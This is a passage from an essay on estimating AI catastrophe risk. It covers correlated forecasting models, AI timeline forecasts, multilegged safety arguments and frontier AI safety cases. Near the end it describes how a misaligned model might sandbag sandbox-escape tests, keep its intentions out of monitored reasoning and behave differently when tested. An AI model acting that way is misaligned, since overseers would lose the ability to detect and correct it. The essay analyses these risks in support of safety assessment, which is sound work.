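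Epidemic forecasters can test their combined forecasts quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecast hub in the United States combined many teams' predictions of weekly deaths, which could be compared with the outcome within weeks. The combined forecast was more consistently accurate than those of the individual teams, although it was less accurate for weeks further ahead.

Climate modellers wait much longer to find out whether their projections were right. They also have fewer independent models than research centres, because centres borrow code from one another. An average that gives every model equal weight therefore counts the shared parts several times. Several models in the collection prepared for the UN climate panel's 2021 report projected faster warming than past temperatures and other evidence supported, so the panel used that evidence to adjust its projections instead of relying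 on the plain average.

### Agreement among related models

If n models have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two of the errors is r, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of further models can raise this above 2. The ten oil models may have agreed that prices would rise because their builders shared the same picture of the market.

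The five-stage AI estimate has a similar problem. Earlier changes to its structure gave 6.0% when two stages depended on a common cause, and 9.9% when every developer had to use a working method and keep using it. The unweighted average of these and the original 2.6% is 6.2%. But all three models use the blogger's figures for the first stage, for a shutdown and ban, and for AI being unable to win. If the chance that a shutdown fails is 80% instead of 40%, all three estimates double, and so does their average. The range from 2.6% to 9.9% doesn't include this uncertainty because it reflects only the assumptions that someone chose to vary.

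### Models of when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasts of AI timelines are the closest thing in this field to a collection of rival models. In a review with forecasts from 2022, Epoch AI compared five models of when transformative AI would arrive (roughly, AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's). The model its staff trusted most, biological anchors, uses the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power it takes to produce intelligence. The second most trusted, semi-informative priors, treats past AI research as a series of failed attempts and estimates how soon to expect a success.

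Each staff member weighted the models by how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate. The table shows the average weights and those of two individuals. The last row shows the results of applying these weights to the models' figures for 2050.

| Model | Chance by 2050 | Average weight | One respondent | Another respondent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
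| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 8% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Count of insights still needed | 8% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Simulating a human brain | 25% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Linear average | | 29% | 26% | 41% |

(Epoch AI's own average is 27%, because it fitted smooth curves to the forecasts first.)

Epoch AI reports that the combined timelines were sensitive to the weights and even more so to the pooling method. For the chance by 2050, however, the weights matter more. The geometric mean of odds gives 24% with the average weights, 5 percentage points below the linear average, while the two respondents' weights give results 15 points apart. The pooling method matters most when estimates differ by large factors, as in the example with 0.1% and 20%. The method probably had a larger effect on the combined median date, since the models' own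 medians ranged from 2052 to beyond the year 3000.

Epoch AI also pooled five judgment-based forecasts, using the geometric mean of odds, and got 57% by 2050, about twice the figure from the models. The forecasters evidently relied on information or arguments that the models left out, or assumed different values for the models' inputs. The five models were therefore a poor guide to the full range of informed opinion.

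### A forecast that changed with its structure

In April 2025 a group that included Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, both of whom had reviewed Carlsmith's report, published a scenario called AI 2027. The scenario rested partly on a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. The model extended a trend in time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person.

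The group gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. A computational physicist who examined the model objected to this choice. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take a limited time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whether the starting point is 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. The original version included no uncertainty about the 10% figure, although that figure largely determined the result. The critic then fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable values. Both curves matched the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. As with the Challenger seals, the past data couldn't show which model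 to use for the case that mattered.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several corrections and paid the critic a $500 reward. They defended their general approach by arguing that a forecast has to include important influences even when nobody has measured them, and that theirs was the least bad model available. Being the least bad is a fair reason to prefer their model to the others, but not a reason to think it is likely to be right.

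The next version, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecast fully automated coding about three to five years later than the previous version did. The forecasters say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. In their main comparison, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of that shift came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and had a bug. Another year came from including the computing power that experiments need. Revised values and projections for other inputs accounted for the remaining two. So roughly three of the five years came from the model's form rather than its inputs.

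The forecast still depends heavily on the choice of curve. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the accelerating trend with a steady exponential one delays the predicted date of automated coding by five years, to 2034. If the steady trend uses the faster growth seen in recent systems, the predicted date is 2030.

The forecasters also published their own views separately from the model's output. In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model had a median of late 2030, but his own median was mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but gave more probability to very early and very late dates.

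These adjustments allow for argument failure without a formula. Lifland had made a similar adjustment before, forecasting 2030 when the earlier model gave December 2028. The new model's later date suggests he was right to choose a later date and should have gone further. But the new model is also his own work, so this only compares two of his forecasts. Publishing both figures at least shows readers how much of a forecast comes from the model and how much from the forecaster's doubts about it.

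### Weights without catastrophes

Researchers can check forecasts of AI capabilities against new systems every few months. But for catastrophes, as with the colliders, years without a disaster are weak evidence and change the models' weights very little. Suppose the three models' estimates of 0.1%, 3% and 20% are for a single decade, and the decade passes safely. Under the models, the chances of that outcome were 99.9%, 97% and 80%, so the weight of the most pessimistic model falls only from 20% to 17%, and the average risk for the next decade falls from 4.95% to 4.3%.

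Intermediate events are more informative if the models give them different probabilities. One model might predict that safety training will keep working as AI systems become more capable, and another that it will start to fail. Forecasters can write down those probabilities in advance and update the models' weights when the results arrive. But a model that predicts the next few years well can still be wrong about the final step.

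Until such evidence arrives, the weights are mostly judgments, and a single average doesn't show how much the result depends on them. Publishing each model's estimate and calculating which weights would change a decision, as with the chance of argument failure, is more useful. In the example, the 20% model would need a weight of about 36% to raise the average above a threshold of 8%, if the weights of the two models with lower estimates stay in a ratio of five to three.

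## When several arguments support the same conclusion

If either of two arguments is enough to support a conclusion, the conclusion loses its support only if both fail. Suppose two arguments that a system is safe each have a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%.

Now suppose the arguments share an assumption that has a 1% chance of being false, and that both fail if it is. Each argument still fails 5% of the time overall, so other causes must sink each one in 4.04% of the cases where the assumption is true. The chance that both fail is

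0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² = 1.16%

If f is each argument's total chance of failing and s is the chance that their shared assumption is false, the chance that both arguments fail is s + (f − s)² / (1 − s).

| Chance that a shared assumption sinks both | Chance that both arguments fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.5% | 0.70% |
| 1% | 1.16% |
| 2.5% | 2.56% |
| 5% | 5% |

If two arguments share an assumption that has a 1% chance of being false, adding a third that also relies on it lowers the chance that all of them fail only to 1.01%, and adding more can never bring it below 1%. Climate models that share code have the same problem.

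Finding a flaw in one argument is also evidence that the other is flawed. In the 1% case, learning that one argument has failed raises the chance that the other has also failed from 5% to 23%. An author who gives up one argument and falls back on another should therefore trust the second one less, unless the flaw clearly affects only the first. Giddings and Mangano guarded against this in their work on black holes by making three arguments and starting the second and third from the assumption that the previous one had failed.

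A second argument for the same estimate reduces the total risk less if it shares an assumption with the first. In the earlier example, a chain estimate of 5% had a 30% chance of failing, in which case the risk was 20%, so the total risk was 9.5%. Suppose a second argument also supports 5%, has the same 30% chance of failing, and would be enough by itself to support the estimate. If the two arguments are independent, both fail 9% of the time and the total risk is 6.4%. If both rely on a theory with a 20% chance of being false, such as the idea that rewarded good behaviour generalises, both fail 21% of the time and the total risk is 8.2%. Someone who would act differently if the risk were above 8% needs to know whether the arguments share such an assumption.

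### When a successful check lowers confidence

*The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines two arguments for the claim that a safety system's software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when it is needed. One argument is that the software passed a series of tests. The other is a formal verification, a proof that the program matches its specification (the written description of what it should do).

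Testing requires an oracle, a way of deciding whether each result was correct. If the oracle is wrong, running more tests won't help, but a proof might, because it doesn't use the oracle. The proof requires a correct specification, though, and someone who misunderstood what the software should do may have put the same mistake into both the oracle and the specification. Littlewood and Wright therefore warn against claiming 99% confidence from two arguments that each give 90%. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third of what it had been.

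They also found that a second argument can succeed completely and still leave people less confident than before. A simplified version of their model, with illustrative numbers, shows how:

- The specification has a 2% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, so is the oracle, half of all programs are dangerous, and every program passes both checks.
- If the specification is right, the oracle still has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case every program passes the tests.
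- With a right specification, 10% of programs are dangerous, and a correct oracle catches all of them. The other 90% are safe enough, but only some are flawless, and only flawless programs pass verification.

After clean tests, the chance that the program is dangerous is 2.2%. A successful proof lowers that to 1.2% if 80% of correctly specified programs are flawless, but raises it to 8.5% if only 10% are. When flawless programs are that rare, a successful proof suggests that the specification may be wrong, and the chance of a wrong specification rises from about 2% to 17%. A wrong specification also means a wrong test oracle, so the clean tests become less reassuring.

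Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. But their finding gives a reviewer reason to ask how often a working check would have produced a given clean result. If a working monitor would normally raise a few alarms during a long training run, a run with no alarms may mean that the monitor is broken.

### The worst case behind a confident claim

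Even with a single argument, assessors have to decide what to do about the remaining doubt. In the early 1990s, British experts assessed the computerised protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The system was originally required to fail on no more than one in 10,000 of the occasions when it was needed, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because there was a simpler backup system whose reliability could be claimed more strongly. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later tests supported it with high confidence.

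Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that some people at the time seemed to think that if they were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues worked out when that is justified.

Suppose an expert is 1 − x confident that the probability of failure is at most y, and says nothing more. In the worst case that fits this statement, the probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and failure is certain if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then

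(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

If an expert is 99% confident in a figure of one in a million, x is 0.01 and y is 0.000001, so the bound is 0.01000099, or about 1%. That is ten thousand times the expert's figure. Nearly all of the bound comes from x, so replacing one in a million with one in a billion would still leave it at about 1%. At Sizewell, an expert would have needed 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000 to treat one in 1,000 as true.

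This is Ord and colleagues' formula with P(X given not-A) set to 100%, so the 1% is an upper limit on the risk. Bishop and colleagues themselves consider this limit too cautious to be useful in practice without further information. Three kinds of information can lower it.

A limit on the probability of failure if the claim is false lowers the overall bound. With a limit of 5%, the overall bound drops from 1% to 0.05%.

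Another argument can come from a record of successful operation. A single success rules out the possibility that the system always fails, and more successes make any high failure rate less likely. The expert may also think the system has some chance of being free of faults. The table shows Bishop and colleagues' results for an expert who starts with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 0.05%.

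| Uses without a failure | No stated chance of being fault-free | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05% | 1.04% | 1.02% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 0.085% | 0.080% | 0.060% | 0.040% |
| 100 | 0.054% | 0.048% | 0.028% | 0.008% |
| 1,000 | 0.050% | 0.042% | 0.019% | 0.003% |

Unless there is some chance that the system is fault-free, the bound can't fall below the original 0.05%, however often the system succeeds. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to judge whether a simple system might be fault-free than how often a complicated, faulty one will fail.

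The bound applies to one use of the system. With 99% confidence in a failure chance of one in a million per use, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 uses is about 1.1% in the worst case, because the 1% doubt is about the same system each time. Treating that 1% as an independent risk on each use would wrongly make failure almost certain.

These ways of tightening the bound are harder to use for AI catastrophe. The table assumes that past uses are representative of future ones and that someone would have noticed any failure. An AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a new model may not behave like the old one. The nearest equivalent to a fault-free program is a model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, but the more capable models become, the harder it is to argue that they lack this ability.

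### Confidence in AI safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk. That claim is either true or false, so a reader also needs to know how confident the developer is in it.

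*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging how far to trust them. It separates confidence in the argument (whether its conclusion follows and its premises are true) from confidence when some risks remain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that confidence under this method can't be reduced to a single measurement, and that reviewers should consider the case for the claim, the case against it, and the remaining doubts.

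That is sensible advice for a review, but anyone weighing a catastrophic risk needs at least a rough estimate of the remaining doubt, because the bound depends almost entirely on it. Listing the doubts is a good start, since it also shows which ones affect several arguments at once.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity. This implies that their arguments are more likely to fail than those in aviation or nuclear power, but not how much more likely. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make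 training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover training by reinforcement learning and not deployment, so confidence in a training case doesn't automatically carry over to a released model.

The guidelines also include ways to find flaws in a safety case. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, lists dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run.

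Individual vetoes stop a majority from overruling a lone reviewer who sees a problem, but they don't make the reviewers independent. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of fatal flaws. All three miss only 2.7% if their misses are independent, but just over 20% if 20% of fatal flaws are invisible to everyone, perhaps because the safety case never mentions the subject. The commentator thezvi has a related worry about the guidelines' reliance on listing risks. He would like developers to follow the guidelines, but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

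By November 2026 OpenAI was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection meant to reduce dependence on any single safeguard. These include aligning the model, monitoring what it does, and confining it to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment.

The evidence for alignment, sandboxing and monitoring may be less independent than the layers themselves. OpenAI tests its sandboxes partly by having its strongest models try to escape, which is informative only if the models try their hardest. Its monitors work better when a model writes down its intentions in its reasoning. A misaligned model might hold back in the escape test and leave its intentions out of its reasoning, so a single failure of alignment could weaken the evidence for all three layers. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain.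 That makes sense, but it makes it important to have evidence for the sandbox that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as attacks by human experts.

### A test for independence

To judge how independent two arguments are, one can list what each relies on and look for overlap.

1. For each argument, write down its theories, data, people and tools. Include the sources behind them, since a specification and an oracle may be separate documents that repeat one person's misunderstanding.
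2. Count the items that appear on both lists.
3. For each shared item, ask whether both arguments would fail if it were wrong. Drop the items whose failure would do little harm.
4. Estimate the chance that at least one of the remaining shared items is wrong. Use that as s in the formula at the start of this section.

Counting the tools and theories that two arguments share helps identify how both could fail together, but the chance that a shared item is wrong matters more than the number of items. Two arguments that share five reliable tools may be more independent than two that share one doubtful theory.

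OpenAI's outside assessments are a good case to try this on. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026 for assessments that complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. The table lists the four claims Apollo will assess and adds the evidence and assumptions that each would probably need.

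| Claim | Main evidence | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records | Assessors can recognise what would encourage it |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Test results | Models behave in tests as they do elsewhere |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitoring records | Monitors would have noticed |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Checks on the monitoring systems | Written reasoning reflects the model's plans |

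The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detectable reasoning. If models can plan subversion without leaving signs, the monitoring records could show no subversion whether or not any model had attempted it. Counting the two claims as independent support would exaggerate the evidence.

The claims also share people and data. A single Apollo team of six will work on the project, using models, records and monitoring systems that OpenAI supplies. Outside assessors reduce the risk that a company's incentives will distort its conclusions, but they don't protect against a gap in the company's records. The claim about training overlaps least with the others, because the assessors can inspect what the training rewarded without relying on the model to reveal its intentions. If the monitoring records already show no sign of a problem, more work on the training claim would probably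 add more confidence than reviewing them again.

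## Putting the corrections together and reporting the result

The blogger's five stages give a 2.6% risk that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Estimating the total risk from AI requires correcting that figure for the chance that his argument fails, then adding the risk from deliberate misuse and an allowance for causes nobody has listed.

| Line | Input | Where it comes from | Risk so far |
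|---|---|---|---|
| Chain estimate | 2.6% | The blogger's five stages | 2.6% |
| Argument failure | 30% chance, and a 10% risk from misaligned AI if it happens | Illustrative | 4.8% |
| Misuse | 8% | The blogger's rough figure for the near future, so illustrative for a longer period | 12.4% |
| Reserve | 2% | Illustrative | 14.2% |

The correction for argument failure is a weighted average, 0.7 × 2.6% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.8%. The other two lines are extra routes, and treating all three as independent gives 1 − 0.952 × 0.92 × 0.98 = 14.2%. If no two routes could happen together, the total would be 14.8%, so assuming independence makes little difference unless the routes strongly tend to coincide.

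The 10% covers only the risk from misaligned AI, so misuse and the reserve come after the averaging. If it covered the risk from every cause once the argument has failed, one would add the other routes to the chain before averaging, and the total would be 11.5%. Readers can't check the sum unless the author says which meaning applies.

The 10% is an average over two ways the estimate could be wrong. If rewarding good behaviour doesn't produce well-behaved systems, stages 2 and 3 both weaken, and the risk could be the 23% calculated earlier. If the blogger instead exaggerates how far AI systems will come to pursue their own goals, the risk might be only 0.5%. Assuming about two in five errors are of the first kind, the average is close to 10%.

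### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. Halving and doubling treats all five inputs alike, while the last two columns use ranges that have some support.

| Input | Total if halved | Total if doubled | Supported range | Total over that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain estimate (2.6%) | 13.4% | 15.8% | 0.7% to 9.9% | 13.0% to 18.8% |
| Chance of argument failure (30%) | 13.2% | 16.2% | 25% to 50% | 13.9% to 15.5% |
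| Risk if the argument fails (10%) | 12.8% | 16.9% | 2.6% to 23% | 12.2% to 17.7% |
| Misuse (8%) | 10.5% | 21.6% | 2.6% to 10% | 9.1% to 16.1% |
| Reserve (2%) | 13.3% | 15.9% | 1.6% to 14.2% | 13.8% to 24.9% |

The ranges for the chain and for argument failure come from earlier sections. A 2.6% risk if the argument fails would mean that its failure makes no difference. The blogger describes his figure for misuse as higher than 2.6% but below 10%. The reserve runs from 1.6%, if the named routes cover 90% of the total risk, to 14.2%, if they cover half.

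Misuse moves the total most when each input changes by the same factor, because it is the largest single term. When each input varies over its supported range, the reserve moves the total most, because so little is known about the reserve. The five-stage chain took most of the work but hardly affects the total, which would still be 12.5% if the chain estimate were zero. Another month of work would therefore improve the estimate of total AI risk more if spent on misuse and missing routes than on whether stage 2 deserves 70%.

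The chance of argument failure has the smallest effect over its range, but only because the risk after failure is fairly close to the chain estimate. If that risk were 50%, raising the chance of failure from 25% to 50% would raise the total from 22.9% to 33.6%. Changing one input at a time does not show these combined effects. The total ranges from about 5% with every input at the favourable end of its range to about 35% with every input at the unfavourable end.

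Someone who would act differently above 8% doesn't need a more precise estimate, since no single change in the table brings the total below that. A 15% threshold is harder to judge, because misuse at 8.9%, a reserve of 3% or a 43% chance of argument failure would each move the total across it, and nobody can estimate those inputs that precisely.

### Inputs that lower the chain's own figure

None of this requires the corrected figure for misaligned AI to be higher than 2.6%. In a footnote to *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a copy of his review, the blogger says he thought of adding a chance that people are saved for some reason he hasn't imagined. He decided against it. Suppose he had included it, at 20%. The chain estimate would fall to 2.1%. Suppose also that he thinks his argument would fail only by exaggerating how goal-directed AI will become, so that the risk after failure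 is 0.5%. Then

0.7 × 2.1% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 1.6%

which is more than a third below the original. The total would still be 11.3%, because misuse and the reserve can only add to it.

Yudkowsky would reject these inputs. By the blogger's account, he argues that errors in a model usually make things worse, just as a mistake in a calculation that a rocket won't fly is unlikely to mean that it will. The blogger replies that this holds for detailed calculations but not for broad arguments about what can't work. I think the rocket comparison mostly restates the disagreement. It fits if survival, like a launch, needs many things to go right, but the two sides dispute whether it does.

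### How corrections go wrong

An author can mistakenly count the same doubt twice. For example, the chain estimate rises to 6.0% if stages 2 and 3 both depend on whether today's methods carry over to more capable systems. An author who adopts the 6.0% and also keeps the 30% chance of argument failure gets 7.2% for misaligned AI. But much of that 30% was doubt about whether the methods carry over. If only a 10% chance of other failures remains, the answer is 6.4%. The sign of this mistake is that the same sentence would justify two inputs. An author can test for this by assuming the doubt has been settled and counting how many inputs would change.

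People may correct a risk estimate only in the direction they prefer. Ord and colleagues expect advocates of a technology to lean towards safety when they build models, and protesters to lean towards danger. They suggest a blue team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a red team that tries to demonstrate a danger. The teams would repeatedly criticise each other's work. An estimate of a few per cent could be wrong in either direction, so a team arguing that the danger is exaggerated would be as useful as the red team.

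Corrections that all point the same way are a warning sign, but they don't prove bias. In his review, the blogger gives the example of someone who estimates a risk at 1%. They remain 90% sure of that figure, but allow an 8% chance that the risk is really zero and a 2% chance that it is 30%. Their estimate rises to 1.5%, even though the downward alternative has four times the weight of the upward one. A reviewer should ask whether the author looked for adjustments in the other direction, not just count how many point each way.

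The seemingly modest assumption "if I'm wrong, it's anyone's guess" puts 50% into the formula, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. With a 30% chance of failure, 2.6% becomes 16.8%. Applying the same correction again gives 26.8%, and a third round gives 33.7%. Starting from zero would give 32.9% after three rounds, so by then the original estimate has almost no influence. Repeating the calculation with a very different starting figure reveals the problem if the answer barely changes.

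Not knowing the answer is no reason to estimate 50%. The blogger notes that someone who found the subject too hard and wrote 50% for each of the argument's five steps would get only 3.1% after multiplying them.

An author can choose the reserve to reach a wanted total. A reserve of 8.6% would bring the total to exactly 20%, any reserve up to 2.9% would keep it below 15%, and nobody can show that either choice is wrong. The author should therefore write down the reserve, with reasons, before calculating the total. A reviewer can then halve the misuse figure and ask whether the reserve should change. An author who wants to raise it to make up the difference has been choosing the reserve to fit the total.

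### Is the correction as subjective as the estimate?

The obvious objection is that these corrections use one set of guesses to fix another. The added inputs have even less evidence behind them than the blogger's stages, and 14.2% looks more scientific than it is.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the decision to launch Challenger, considers a version of this complaint, that the Challenger engineers had objective probabilities and people worried about AI don't. It replies that the difference is one of degree. Risk managers commonly have to draw imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' judgments, and they can't avoid doing so when doing nothing is one of the options. Draper's six models of the Challenger seals support that reply.

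That defends using rough numbers, but not these particular ones. A better reply is that the uncorrected estimate contains the same inputs, set to values its author never chose. Quoting 2.6% as the total risk from AI assumes that misuse, the reserve and the effect of argument failure are all zero. A critic who finds 30% arbitrary can propose another figure, and the table above shows the result.

The complaint could also lead to an endless regress, because the corrections could be wrong too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the 14.2% estimate is badly built, and that the right figure would then lie between 5% and 35%. The estimate moves to somewhere between 12.4% and 18.4%. That change is enough to matter when the threshold is 15%, but a further round of doubt would change the estimate less, unless the author moves it towards 50% in each round.

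The complaint still justifies one limit on how people may use the total. They can use it to judge whether a decision is safe across the plausible inputs, but not to rank one policy above another when the totals are 14.2% and 13.9%.

### Reporting the result

A risk estimate is clearer when each part has its own line, because a single total doesn't show which parts are judgments about AI and which are allowances for error. These lines go below a statement of the outcome, the period and the date of the estimate.

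| Line | Figure | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI, if the argument is sound | 2.6% | Evidence on whether safety training keeps working as models become more capable |
| Chance that the argument fails | 30% | A serious flaw, or an independent estimate built from scratch |
| Misaligned AI, if the argument fails | 10% | Evidence on which part of the argument is weakest |
| Misuse | 8% | Studies of how much AI helps attackers and defenders |
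| Reserve | 2% | New routes from outside reviewers, or a thorough search that finds none |
| Total | 14.2% (about 5% to 35%) | Any of the above |

The author should also say which lines assume that people will respond to the danger. Harms objects to the reasoning "we might stop, so the risk is low" because it treats a choice as a forecast. The blogger's stage 4 gives a 60% chance of a shutdown and ban, which lowers his chain estimate from 6.5% to 2.6%. If a government took the 2.6% as a reason not to prepare for a shutdown, the estimate would no longer hold, because it depends on a shutdown being likely.

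Climate scientists have been working on a similar reporting problem for decades. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how much experts agree. They express likelihood separately, as a probability or with a fixed term such as "unlikely" (0 to 33%), "very unlikely" (0 to 10%) or "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%).

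Several of the rules fit the AI estimate well. Authors should evaluate a conditional finding separately from the finding it depends on. They should state their assumptions and estimate the role of structural uncertainty, which experts tend to underestimate. And they shouldn't write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know.

The IPCC's rules fit less well. Its terms would label the 14.2% "unlikely", which is an odd word for a one in seven chance of losing everything. Its guidance prefers a numerical range where there is enough information. More seriously, the guidance requires high confidence before authors state a likelihood. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, it tells them to describe both and give no number. That protects the panel's credibility, but readers who have to make a decision will then choose a number privately, where nobody can criticise it. For AI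 risk I would print the figure and put "low confidence" beside it.

The label "low confidence" needs explaining, because readers may take it as a reason to adjust the 14.2% again, when that total already allows for the argument being wrong. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2017) states that in the previous assessment, confidence meant the correctness of the underlying data, models or analyses, which is close to the chance that an argument is sound. The 2010 guidance states that confidence is not a probability. In that sense, "low confidence" means that readers should expect the figure to be revised, but it gives them no reason to raise or lower it themselves.

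AI safety reviews rely more on words. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Readers can't tell from this which is most likely. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called the probability of losing control of AI "particularly contested" and listed the missing evidence, such as analysis of which capabilities a loss of control would require. This list serves the same purpose as the last column above, but without figures, readers can't see how much each gap matters.

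Readers can also mistake a description of weak evidence for a claim that the risk is low. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored the published evidence and found "weak plausibility", but added that this reflects immature evaluation methods and doesn't mean that the risk is low. Reporting risk and confidence on separate lines would make this warning largely unnecessary.

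### Revising the figures later

**When a safeguard fails.** Suppose systems able to seize power exist and ordinary training has plainly failed to align them, but no disaster has followed yet. Deleting the first two factors from the chain leaves 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 9.6%. The remaining factors may also need to change, because the failure is evidence about them. In the earlier example, it lowered the chance that new methods would work from 70% to 30%, so the 0.3 becomes 0.7 and the chain estimate rises to 22.4%.

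The failure may also be evidence against the argument as a whole. It had a 30% chance under the blogger's argument. If it had a 60% chance when the argument is unsound, the chance that the argument is unsound rises from 30% to 46%. He should make both changes in full only if the reasons for them are different.

Apparent success also needs careful interpretation. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a clean test result supports stage 2 less than it once did. The blogger expects AI to cause accidents larger than Chernobyl before any system could take over the world. If capable systems arrive without such an accident, that is some evidence for stage 2, since the systems may be aligned. But it also makes stage 4 less likely, because that stage requires an alarming event to provoke the ban.

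Suppose an incident reveals a route that was not on the list, with a 1% risk. Moving that 1% out of the reserve leaves the total at 14.2%, but the author must then decide whether the remaining 1% is still enough. If the incident suggests that the search was poor and the author raises the reserve to 3%, the total becomes 15.9%. A new route with a 5% risk would show that the original reserve was too small, and the total should rise even if the author expects no more surprises.

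When someone finds an error, the author should correct every part of the estimate it affects. The blogger raised his last factor because AI models could probably run on a personal computer, and he marked the change in the text. But if they can, a worldwide ban is also harder to enforce. Lowering stage 4 from 60% to 50% for that reason would take the chain estimate to 3.2%. Once corrected, a mistake no longer contributes to the chance of argument failure, though a basic mistake is a reason to suspect others.

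Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that estimates can stay closer to earlier values than the evidence justifies, and that groups converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each team member write down a figure before the discussion starts. When the team revises its estimate, it would help if at least one member hadn't seen the old total.

### A checklist for a reviewer

1. Find the outcome, the period and the date. Check that every line uses the same outcome and period.
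2. Read each step with the earlier ones written into it. Cross out any reason that the earlier steps have already ruled out.
3. Look for one fact that would change two steps. If there is one, recalculate the chain separately for each answer and average the results.
4. Ask the author to write the opposite list, of steps to safety instead of steps to disaster, and to explain any gap between the two answers.
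5. Have someone else estimate the same event with different categories.
6. Ask people from other fields for routes to the catastrophe before they see the list. Give each new route one line.
7. Check that the chance of argument failure and the risk after failure use the same definition of failure, and that the author says which routes the second figure covers.
8. Ask what the reserve rests on, and whether the author chose it before seeing the total.
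9. For each doubt, count the lines it affects. If there is more than one, ask for a separate reason for each.
10. Look for the best adjustment in the direction the author didn't take.
11. Set the chain estimate to zero. If the total barely moves, say so next to the total.
12. Work out how far each input would have to move to change the decision, and whether anyone could rule that out.
13. Check that the author has named events that would change each line, and has kept the earlier versions.
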